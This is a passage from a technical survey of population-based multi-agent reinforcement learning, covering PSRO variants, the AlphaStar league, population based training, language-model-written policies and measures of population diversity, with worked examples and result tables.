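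α-Rank ranks policies by which others they beat, whereas a best response maximizes the margin of victory. Muller and colleagues fixed this mismatch by training each new policy to beat as large a share of the mixture as possible, by any margin. X meets this objective because it beats every policy in the mixture.

They also warn that the guarantee does not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. The counting argument would work in any finite game if the solver returned an equilibrium each time. But computing an equilibrium is intractable in general, and a game may have several with very different payoffs. Reaching an equilibrium may also be worth little, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

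### When training misses the best response

Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best response, and without one the argument for stopping no longer holds. Suppose that in round 2 of the double oracle run, training against $a_3$ stalls and returns another copy of $a_3$. The copy earns 0, the same as the original, so the run appears to have finished. Exploitability is zero in the matrix of $a_1$ and $a_3$, but it is 4 in the full game because each player could gain 2 by switching to $a_2$.

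These errors don't accumulate across rounds. If each trained response earns within $\varepsilon$ of the true best response, and neither response improves on the current mixture, then each player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 2. But determining $\varepsilon$ in a large game would require the best response that training failed to find.

The counting argument is also weaker, because two training runs almost never produce identical networks. The population can therefore keep growing with policies that have different parameters but play in much the same way.

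Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to reproduce its own average behaviour over training. They used Leduc poker, a game small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. The six-card deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and there is a round of betting before the dealer reveals a shared card and another after.

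PSRO and its parallel version became less exploitable faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off and ended up more exploitable. But they earned more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents. One of these opponents acted at random, and two came from counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving poker that goes through the whole game tree.

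Lanctot and colleagues suggest a reason for each result. PSRO mixes whole policies, so if only two of them ever reach a certain situation late in a hand, the mixture can only combine what those two would do there, whereas an averaged network can learn finer probabilities. But a policy trained against a range of opponents learns to recognise a weak one from its bets and adjust during the hand. The same trade-off seems to appear in the solver settings. In the parallel version, a minimum-probability setting of $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability, while $\gamma = 0.1$ gave the best results against fixed opponents.

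### Cheaper responses and better additions

Most of the work in PSRO is training the responses. In the standard version, each player trains separately, and the games used to train one player are not used to train the others. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) let all players play the current meta-strategy once, record the games, and train every player's response on them. With two players, this halves the number of training episodes by construction, so the experiments had to test whether the responses were still good.

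In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the simple version's results were almost as good as PSRO's. In Leduc poker, it stalled at a higher exploitability than PSRO. A recording of old policies contains few examples of the moves a better policy would make, so an agent can learn little about those moves from it.

Bighashdel and colleagues tried several remedies. A cautious version copied the old behaviour wherever data was scarce, which helped a little. Adding random moves also helped if there were few of them. The best remedy was to let the half-trained new policy make some of the moves during recording. This came close to PSRO's exploitability in Leduc poker with half the training episodes. Going back to separate training in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap and required a few more episodes. In three continuous games of chasing and pushing, the best version performed about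 as well as PSRO, although the researchers could only estimate exploitability there by training opponents.

They also proved that the final regret in a two-player zero-sum game is at most $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$, where $\delta$ is the new behaviour's share of the recorded play, $\varepsilon$ is the most by which responses fall short of the best, and $R$ is the range of payoffs. But the best results came at $\delta = 0.5$, where the bound is $\varepsilon + R$. No player can gain more than $R$ by switching, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at that setting, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

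*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the training step with a language model that writes the best response as a program. People can read this program, unlike the weights of a neural network.

Zhang and colleagues changed the criterion for choosing which response to add. Standard PSRO adds whatever beats the current meta-strategy, even if it doesn't improve the population as a whole. They measure a population by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. In the three-strategy game, the population of $a_1$ and $a_3$ has $a_3$ as its equilibrium, which loses 2 to $a_2$. A mixture of 41 percent $a_1$ and 59 percent $a_3$ loses only 1.22 to its best response, but this can't be seen from the matrix because $a_2$ isn't in it.

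In each round, Global PSRO generates a pool of mixtures of earlier policies, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random. A single network takes each mixture as an input and learns a response to it. The algorithm then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

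The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards, in which players secretly bid cards for prizes. All methods had the same budget of simulated steps, including those Global PSRO spent on choosing between candidates. NeuPL is an earlier method that stores the whole population in one network. The figures are estimated exploitability, averaged over the two players:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
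|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global PSRO** | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| **PSRO, Nash solver** | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| **PSRO, uniform solver** | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| **PSRO, projected replicator dynamics** | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| **NeuPL, α-Rank solver** | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO did better after 38.4 million steps than PSRO with a Nash solver did after four times as many. It also did better in Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, and beat variants that reward new policies for being different. In Kuhn poker the Nash solver was slightly ahead at times, which makes sense because a handful of policies soon covers most of such a small game. Choosing among the candidates at random removed most of the advantage, so the selection step seems to matter more than the larger pool.

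The Goofspiel results have two limitations. The final scores come from a longer run of the same kind of procedure that chose the policies, so a weakness that this procedure tends to miss would go undetected in both selection and scoring. Global PSRO was also compared only with other versions of PSRO in these experiments. It has not yet been compared with the ordinary policy gradient methods that beat the original PSRO in Rudolph and colleagues' tests.

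Projected replicator dynamics comes last in this table, although Wang and colleagues had found it better than double oracle later in training in Leduc poker. No solver is best in every game, so it is natural to automate their design.

Li, Schultz and colleagues did this in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from the uniform solver and scored each candidate by the exploitability PSRO reached with it on four small games. The winning program had many parts, including settings that changed during training and a bonus for rarely used policies. When the researchers removed the parts one at a time, they found that several contributed almost nothing.

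They then wrote a much simpler solver around the useful core. For each player, it computes each policy's payoff against the opponents' current mixture and subtracts the unweighted average payoff over the population. It adds up these differences over many steps and plays each policy in proportion to its total, leaving out policies whose total is negative. It returns the average of the mixtures over these steps. The solver takes 1,000 steps for a single policy and 20 more for each policy added.

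Li and colleagues tested both solvers on 18 games, including the four used in the search, and compared them with five established ones. Both ranked in the top three on every game and had the lowest exploitability on 12. The simple solver's exploitability was about 13 percent lower than the original discovery's on a typical game outside the search, but about 9 percent higher on the four search games, a sign that some of the original's extra components had been fitted to those games. Both solvers also beat the established ones on thousands of randomly generated games with three to five players.

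The simple solver still uses only the payoffs in the matrix, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to it, and in some games it will have to add every strategy or fail. The discovery also came from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and another run might have produced something different. All these tests used exact best responses and payoffs, which was possible because even the largest game had fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations. It is an open question whether the solvers keep their advantage when a neural network has to learn the responses.

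## How have large training populations been built?

In standard PSRO, each round must finish before the next begins. This is practical in Leduc poker, but in StarCraft a single policy may need weeks of training, so hundreds of rounds would take years. The largest projects therefore train many policies at once, and most choose opponents by simpler rules than solving a payoff matrix.

### Copying from better learners

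One of these rules comes from a method for tuning hyperparameters. The best learning rate often changes in the course of a run, and nobody knows the right schedule in advance. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train many networks in parallel with different settings and let the weak ones copy the strong ones. In one version for reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

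1. Every learner trains for 1 to 10 million steps.
2. The algorithm ranks the learners by their average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. A learner in the bottom 20 percent copies the network weights and hyperparameters of a random learner in the top 20 percent.
4. It multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continues training.

A toy example from the paper shows why copying helps. Two learners maximise $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, starting with both parameters at 0.9. One learner's settings let it reduce only $\theta_0$, and the other's only $\theta_1$, so each alone gets stuck at $1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$. When the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, because it lets one learner continue where the other stopped.

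The researchers compared the method with random search, which trains the same number of learners but never copies between them. On 15 tasks in a 3D environment, a population of 40 raised the best agent's average score from 93 percent of human performance with random search to 106 percent. On four Atari games, a population of 80 raised it from 147 to 181 percent, but on small StarCraft II tasks it rose only from 36 to 39 percent. In the 3D tasks, training with the final hyperparameters from the start did worse than changing them during training. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, and the benefit of larger populations levelled off somewhere above 20 to 40.

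### When the score depends on the other learners

In these tasks, a learner's score depends only on how well it plays, but in a multi-agent game it also depends on who else is in the population. Copying can then remove a policy that the others still need as an opponent. Suppose ten learners play rock-paper-scissors against each other, with six playing rock, two paper and two scissors. Paper scores 4 (six wins and two losses), rock 0 and scissors −4. If the two scissors players copy paper, no one is left to beat paper.

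In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used this kind of copying to train agents to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooter Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. They trained 30 agents together on randomly generated maps, giving them only the screen image and the game's points. They drew each agent's teammates and opponents from the population, favouring those with similar Elo ratings so that the result was usually uncertain.

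The reward for winning comes only once, after thousands of actions, which is too little to learn from. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Agents learned to maximise these rewards through reinforcement learning, while copying and random changes favoured agents whose internal rewards led to wins. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and one with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving before it matched strong human players.

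The evolved agents did better than strong humans on maps that neither had seen before. A team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Two professional game testers then practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours, but won only 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent. Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions, as they responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and humans took 559. But when the researchers lowered the agents' tagging accuracy to roughly the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did.

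In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents in simulated two-against-two football. They drew the four players of each match uniformly from the population. An agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another agent, based on their ratings, fell below 47 percent. Because this is a gap of only about 21 points on the usual Elo scale, they added waiting periods after each copy to keep the population diverse. Evolution also set how far into the future agents counted each internal reward. Over time, the agents' rewards shifted from short-term individual aims to the result of the match, and their play went from random movement to chasing the ball and then to teamwork.

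The football agents also show the weakness of using ratings to decide which policies to replace. Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging, which gives weight only to policies in an equilibrium mixture, to choose test opponents from ten teams produced by earlier training runs. It selected three teams, which formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its matches against B, B 71.1 percent against C, and C 65.3 percent against A. A rule based on ratings may therefore break such a cycle by deleting one of its teams.

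### The AlphaStar league

In both of these populations, every opponent is still learning, so a strategy can disappear when the agents that played it change how they play, even if nobody overwrites them. AlphaStar, a program that plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, keeps permanent copies of its agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call the growing collection a league and its frozen policies players.

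Every agent starts as a network trained to imitate 971,000 human games. Twelve agents then learn by reinforcement, four for each of the game's three races. They differ in whom they play, when the league saves a copy, and whether they start again afterwards:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and older main agents they can no longer beat | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them | All past players |
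| **League saves a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| **Reset to the imitation network** | Never | Always, after each copy | 25% chance after each copy |

Only the main agents have to play well against everyone. A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents, and may lose badly to other players. If it wins less than 20 percent of its games, it spends half its time playing earlier, easier versions of the main agents, because it would learn little from losing constantly. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat. Exploiters are also reset, which encourages them to find new weaknesses instead of refining an old one.

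Frozen opponents come from a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. With the uniform weights of ordinary fictitious play, a strong learner wastes many games on opponents it always beats. The prioritised rule draws opponent $B$ for learner $A$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])},$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents. The default is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that $A$ still loses to. A higher $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest ones. The alternative $f(x) = x(1-x)$ favours opponents of about equal strength, and is used for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling. Suppose the learner beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time:

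| Rule | Share of games against the 90% opponent | 50% opponent | 10% opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **$(1-x)^2$** | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| **$x(1-x)$** | 21% | 58% | 21% |

This rule needs only the learner's own win rates, which form one row of the payoff matrix, and no equilibrium calculation. A central program updates the win rates during training, so an opponent's weight falls as soon as the learner starts to beat it. Unlike an equilibrium, the rule gives extra weight to duplicates, so ten copies of a hard opponent together get ten times the weight of one.

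Training took 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each of the twelve agents, and produced almost 900 players. On the official online ladder, the final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players, while the imitation networks ranked above 84 percent. The agents played anonymously, so human opponents could not study them.

### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also removed parts of the system in a smaller setup with one map, one race and at most 10 billion training steps. They rated the results on an Elo scale on which a player that never acts scores 0. They also measured forgetting, by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaging it over training:

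| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Past versions, uniform** | 1,143 | 69% |
| **Past versions, prioritised** | 1,273 | 70% |
| **Current version only (self-play)** | 1,519 | 46% |
| **Half self-play, half prioritised** | 1,540 | 71% |

The self-play agent was rated almost as high as the agent trained on the mixture, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Training against a population is supposed to prevent this kind of forgetting. Training only on past versions did prevent it, but took much longer to produce a strong agent.

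These runs had no exploiters. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The researchers also scored each league as a whole by how well its equilibrium mixture did against another population's. With the same two additions, this score rose from 6 percent to 35 and then to 62.

Two things may inflate the measured benefit of exploiters. A league with exploiters trains more agents, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Also, 40 of the 57 opponents used for the ratings came from the full AlphaStar league, including 20 league exploiters, so agents that had trained against exploiters were better prepared for the test.

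Human data made a bigger difference than any choice of opponents. Without it, the rating was 149, below the 418 rating of the game's easiest built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, and adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400. Rewarding agents for following build orders sampled from human games added the remaining 140 points. The league therefore didn't have to discover most of its strategies from scratch.

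Over the 44 days, the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. But each exploiter had at most 4 billion steps to find a weakness before it was reset, so an exploiter with more time might have found weaknesses that these missed.

The payoff matrix of the finished league also depends heavily on which agents are included. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios in which each player beats the next at least 70 percent of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, so a matrix of main agents alone would look nearly transitive. Exploiters make up most of the league, but not by enough to explain a ratio of 15,000 to 1.

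*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals, which helped them find weaknesses in the main agents and the league. It also trained agents to model what their opponent was doing and respond during the match.

### Prioritised opponents for drones

Prioritised sampling also works with far fewer policies. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one small drone to catch another. The pursuer has ten seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the evader. Training runs for 13 generations. In each generation, a new pursuer and a new evader start from the previous generation's networks and train against frozen opponents from earlier generations. A few hand-written controllers also stay in the populations.

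Their sampling rule divides 70 percent of the probability equally among the opponents and assigns the remaining 30 percent by AlphaStar's formula with $p = 2$. In the example with three opponents, the shares would be 24, 30 and 46 percent, so the learner would still face the easy opponent often.

The researchers compared this rule with uniform sampling and with training only against the latest opponent, using three runs of each. They tested each method's final drones against those of the other two and recorded the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader. The average was 0.59 for prioritised sampling, 0.40 for uniform sampling and 0.27 for the latest opponent only. With more varied starting positions, the figures fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15. Prioritised sampling used about 6 percent more simulation because it had to estimate win rates, but this is unlikely to explain differences this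 large.

Uniform sampling did better than prioritised sampling against evaders on preset paths, because the prioritised sampler's list of opponents grouped hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders into one entry. Once the pursuer could catch the moving evaders, the sampler rated the whole entry as easy, so the pursuer rarely practised against the hovering one and became bad at catching it. Giving the hovering evader its own entry solved the problem, because the sampler could then prioritise it separately.

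The controllers also worked on real drones without further training. The prioritised pursuer made 27 captures in 31 flights. It caught the prioritised evader in all five of their flights, but caught the evader trained with uniform sampling in only two of five. Other pursuers caught the prioritised evader in three of 11 flights. The researchers counted a capture at 15 centimetres in these flights because the propeller guards can touch before the drones' centres come within 10. Each pairing had only two to five flights, so the results are weak evidence about which sampling rule is better.

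### One network for many policies

Saving every policy separately takes a lot of storage. An AlphaStar network uses 55 million weights to play, so 900 players require about 50 billion. Each PSRO response trained from scratch also has to relearn basic skills such as moving and aiming.

Neural population learning, the NeuPL method from the Goofspiel comparison, trains a single network for the whole population. The network takes in what the agent observes and a list of probabilities describing the mixture of opponents it should respond to. Each policy is the same network with a different list. In the three-strategy game used earlier to compare solvers, the list for "only $a_1$" should make the network play $a_3$, and the list for "only $a_3$" should make it play $a_2$.

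In training, the algorithm picks one policy's list, draws an opponent from the mixture it describes, and runs the network on both sides with the corresponding inputs. It then updates the weights to improve the chosen policy's response. A population of 900 requires storing one network with 55 million weights and 900 lists totaling fewer than a million numbers.

Sharing weights also saves training, because skills learned for one policy are available to all the others. Nobody has to decide when a response is good enough to freeze, whereas PSRO with a limited budget may stop too early and permanently keep an undertrained policy. The drawback is that an update to one policy changes the weights used by all of them, so training has to keep returning to earlier policies, and previously measured payoffs may no longer be correct.

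Sharing may explain why NeuPL did best at the smallest budget in the Goofspiel comparison, although it also used a different solver from the PSRO versions.

AlphaStar's main agents do something similar on a smaller scale. Their network can take a build order as an extra input, so one set of weights can play many openings.

### Policies written as programs

A program is a much more compact policy than a neural network, and a language model can write one without playing millions of games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* keeps the PSRO loop and solves the matrix for an equilibrium in each round. It then asks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that beats those in the current mixture. The prompt contains the rules of the game, the required format, and the current programs, as code or as a summary in words.

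The study compares three ways of doing this. The simplest accepts the first attempt. Another tests the program against the mixture and has it revised up to ten times if it loses. The most thorough uses AlphaEvolve to generate many variants and select among them. An earlier system, LLM-PSRO, generated several candidates and kept the best, without using the test results to improve them.

In the first test, a match was 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, and the opponents were 43 programs from past competitions, many with patterns that a good player can detect. The second was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium strategy. The table shows the average score against all opponents and the loss to the most difficult one, after 20 rounds:

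| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Leduc poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First attempt** | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| **Up to ten revisions** | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| **AlphaEvolve** | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| **PSRO with neural networks** | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

More thorough search reduced the worst loss in both games, but in rock-paper-scissors it also lowered the average. The equilibrium gives weak opponents little weight, so a program optimised against it gains little from exploiting them. With revisions, showing the model the opponents' code instead of a summary raised the average to 159.8, with a worst loss of 37.7. Hiding the opponents altogether led to a worst loss of 614.2.

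Showing the model the five policies with the most weight also worked better than showing it every policy above a minimum weight. The equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy, and a program written to beat only that one tends to be fragile.

The programs can adapt during a match. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate whether a raise is worthwhile. It soon bluffs with any hand against the opponent that always folds. The best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors at once and gives far more weight to those that have recently been right.

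Beating neural PSRO in rock-paper-scissors is a low standard, because a player that throws at random would average about zero. A language model that chose every throw scored 193.2, better than the programs on average, but it needs 1,000 model calls per match. The version with revisions needs at most 220 calls to write its population, and none to play. Gemini's training data probably included descriptions of rock-paper-scissors strategies, which may have helped it in this test.

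The worst losses were also measured against only 43 opponents in one game and three in the other. No one trained a new opponent to beat the finished programs, so they may be much more exploitable than these losses suggest. It is unclear whether the method can handle a game like StarCraft, where just describing the situation and the opponents could exceed what a language model can read at once.

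## How large and how diverse must a population be?

AlphaStar's league grew to almost 900 policies, while the Capture the Flag agents came from a population of 30. In a purely transitive game, where a stronger policy beats every weaker one, training against one opponent at a time would have been enough. The population size needed therefore depends on how many policies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and on the skill level at which those cycles occur.

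Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that most games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of policies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow because the best players make few mistakes that a particular style could exploit. The middle is wide because there are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own counters. The bottom is narrow because few policies lose to everyone.

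The cycles can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this by having each player use its early moves to encode which strategy it is following. Each player then decodes the opponent's moves and plays towards the result that a fixed table gives for that pair of strategies. If the moves can carry $n$ bits while either player can still win, any table of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies can occur, including one with a cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

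No sensible player would follow such a strategy. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that training will run into them.

### Why covering a layer forces progress

In the simplest version of the model, the policies fall into layers. Each policy beats every policy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose each new policy must beat every policy in the population and then replaces the oldest one.

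The new policy can't come from a layer below the population's best policy, because it would lose to that policy. It can come from the same layer only if it is not already in the population, since no policy beats itself. If the population is large enough to hold the whole layer, it eventually contains every policy in that layer, and the next policy has to come from a higher one. Above the widest part of the top, each layer is no larger than the one below it, so the same population size is enough for all the higher layers. A population that starts below the widest part must be large enough to hold the widest layer.

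A game from McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, shows this on a small scale. It adds to rock-paper-scissors a strategy X that beats the other three by a smaller margin:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **X** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Self-play with exact best responses cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It never reaches X, because the winning move in rock-paper-scissors always earns 1 and X earns only 0.4. With three places in the population, X is guaranteed to enter by the argument above. Two are enough here, because X is the only strategy that beats both rock and paper.

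Real games don't divide this neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues replace layers with Nash clusters. They solve the matrix for an equilibrium, put the policies it uses in the first cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. In the example, X forms the first cluster, and rock, paper and scissors form the second. A cluster's equilibrium mixture at least ties with every policy in the weaker clusters, so none of them can beat every member of the cluster. A new policy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster.

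The width of the game's widest layer gives a sufficient population size, but finding it would require searching the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game. A more practical result is that training that starts from stronger policies needs to cover fewer strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues list imitating human play as one way to start from stronger policies, which fits the large effect of human data on AlphaStar.

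### Evidence from real games

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Hex and Go on tiny boards, and the AlphaStar league. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, so they had to sample strategies. For each board game they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the search depth and the random seed. They also added players that tried to lose. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest at medium strength.

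They then trained on these matrices with populations of different sizes. They always replaced the oldest policy with the weakest one that beat the population on average, a deliberately unhelpful choice. Small populations cycled instead of improving. Above a critical size that varied by game, almost all runs reached the strongest policies. In the disc game, which is entirely cyclic, no population size helped.

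Colonel Blotto doesn't fit the model. Its clusters keep growing as players get stronger, because a good player has to be unpredictable about which areas get the most coins. Kuhn poker looks similar. A population large enough for weaker policies could therefore be too small near the equilibrium.

The shape also depends partly on which policies are sampled. Including players that try to lose helps create the narrow bottom. AlphaStar's agents all tried to win, but the league still has a narrow bottom because later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which never had a chance to adapt. Czarnecki and colleagues say a fairer sample of StarCraft policies would probably show only the upper half of the shape.

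Records of human games avoid some of these problems. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in games from two online platforms, with the most cycling at Elo ratings of 1300 to 1700. The shape hardly changed between 2013 and 2020. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

Cycles also make a game slower to solve. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, ran double oracle on games with ten strategies. It solved transitive games in a small, fixed number of rounds. When only the last strategy was changed so that it closed a cycle, double oracle needed substantially more rounds, because the equilibrium then used more strategies.

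### Measuring a whole population

When policies beat each other in a cycle, a single policy's score gives little information, so Balduzzi and colleagues measure populations instead. They start with the empirical gamescape, the set of all mixtures of the payoff matrix's rows. Each point in it lists what one mixture of policies earns against each opponent. For rock-paper-scissors, the rows are $(0,-1,1)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, and their mixtures fill a triangle with the equal mixture, $(0,0,0)$, at its centre. In a transitive game, the gamescape is a line segment because policies differ only in skill.

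To compare populations $P$ and $Q$, let one player choose from $P$ and the other from $Q$. With $A$ as the matrix of payoffs between them and $(p,q)$ as an equilibrium of that game, the relative population performance is

$$v(P,Q) = p^{\top} A\, q.$$

Suppose $P$ contains rock and paper, and $Q$ contains all three strategies. The best mixture over $P$ plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. It loses $\tfrac13$ on average against either paper or scissors, so $v(P,Q) = -\tfrac13$. Adding scissors to $P$ raises this to 0. Adding policies can never lower a population's performance against a fixed rival, because the best mixture can give them zero probability.

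This measure reflects what a population can guarantee, but not how well it exploits weak opponents. For example, weakened versions of rock, paper and scissors might beat each other by 0.1 instead of 1. In the disc game, this trio ties with the full-strength trio, although the full-strength paper would win far more than the weakened one against an opponent who always plays rock.

Effective diversity is meant to capture this difference. It adds up the wins between policies, weighted by how often the population's equilibrium $p$ uses them, and ignores the losses:

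$$d(P) = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins worth 1, and each pairing has weight $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$, so the effective diversity is $\tfrac39 = \tfrac13$. For the feeble trio it is $\tfrac1{30}$. If X joins the full-strength trio, the equilibrium puts all its weight on X, which ties with itself, and effective diversity falls to zero. This happens even though the other three still beat each other in a cycle, because the measure counts variety only among the best policies.

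### Training each policy on its strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues turned this measure into a training method called rectified Nash. In each round, every policy that the current equilibrium uses gets a successor. The successor trains against the equilibrium mixture, restricted to the policies that its predecessor beats or ties.

Ignoring a policy's weaknesses during training is meant to keep the population diverse. Training rock against scissors, which it already beats, makes it a better rock. Training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors, and training paper against scissors would make paper more like rock. The policies would become more similar and the gamescape would shrink.

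Unlike PSRO with a Nash solver, rectified Nash may keep adding policies after its population contains an equilibrium mixture of the full game, because it is also designed to find the best ways of exploiting different opponents.

In Colonel Blotto and differentiable Lotto, rectified Nash had better relative population performance than self-play, PSRO with a uniform solver and PSRO with a Nash solver. The advantage held across a wide range of training budgets. In Lotto, it was also the only method that enlarged the gamescape in every round. However, relative population performance only compares the populations with one another, so a population can beat the other three and still be exploitable by a policy that none of them contains.

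### Where rectified Nash fails

Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warned that if every policy has a weakness that no other policy shares, the method will keep finding these weaknesses. The population then fills with specialists that each beat one opponent, and the gamescape grows without play improving much.

McAleer and colleagues used the game with X to show that the method can also stop too early. Starting from rock, it adds paper and then scissors, after which the equilibrium is an equal mixture of the three. Rock's successor trains against rock and scissors, half the time each. Rock earns 0.5 against that pair and X earns only 0.4, so the best response is the rock already in the population. The same happens for paper and scissors. Training ends without X, even though X earns 0.4 against any mixture of the other three. PSRO with a Nash solver does find X, because rock, paper and scissors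 each earn 0 against the equal mixture of all three.

The counterexample depends on which version of the method is used. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the method in words as above, but their formula keeps all three opponents and counts only the successor's wins. Under that formula, rock earns $\tfrac13$ and X earns 0.4, so X would be the exact best response. Lowering X's winning margin from 0.4 to 0.3 makes the counterexample work under both versions, because X then earns less than rock and neither version reaches the equilibrium.

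The failure also occurs outside that one constructed game. In random symmetric games with 60 strategies, McAleer and colleagues found that rectified Nash rarely got close to an equilibrium, even with exact best responses. In Leduc poker, it never reached low exploitability. Muller and colleagues had already seen it fail in Kuhn poker.

In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) add that training only the current winners is risky because weak policies may be stepping stones to strong ones. They also note that in StarCraft, fixing an agent's weaknesses mattered more than building on its strengths. AlphaStar's prioritised sampling gives an agent more games against the opponents that beat it, which is the reverse of rectified Nash.

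### Different behaviour or different results?

Later methods mostly keep the ordinary best response and add a bonus for being different. A new policy $\pi$ maximises

$$u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \cdot \text{diversity}(\pi),$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's meta-strategy and $\lambda$ sets how much difference is worth. The methods disagree about what counts as different.

Payoff diversity, also called response diversity, compares rows of the matrix $A$. Perez Nieves and colleagues roughly count the distinct rows with $\sum_k \lambda_k/(1+\lambda_k)$, where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $AA^{\top}$. Adding X to rock-paper-scissors raises this measure from 1.5 to 2.15 but lowers effective diversity from $\tfrac13$ to 0, so X makes the population more diverse by one measure and less diverse by the other. In tens of games with strong cycles, training with their measure led to exploitability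 no higher than that of earlier PSRO methods.

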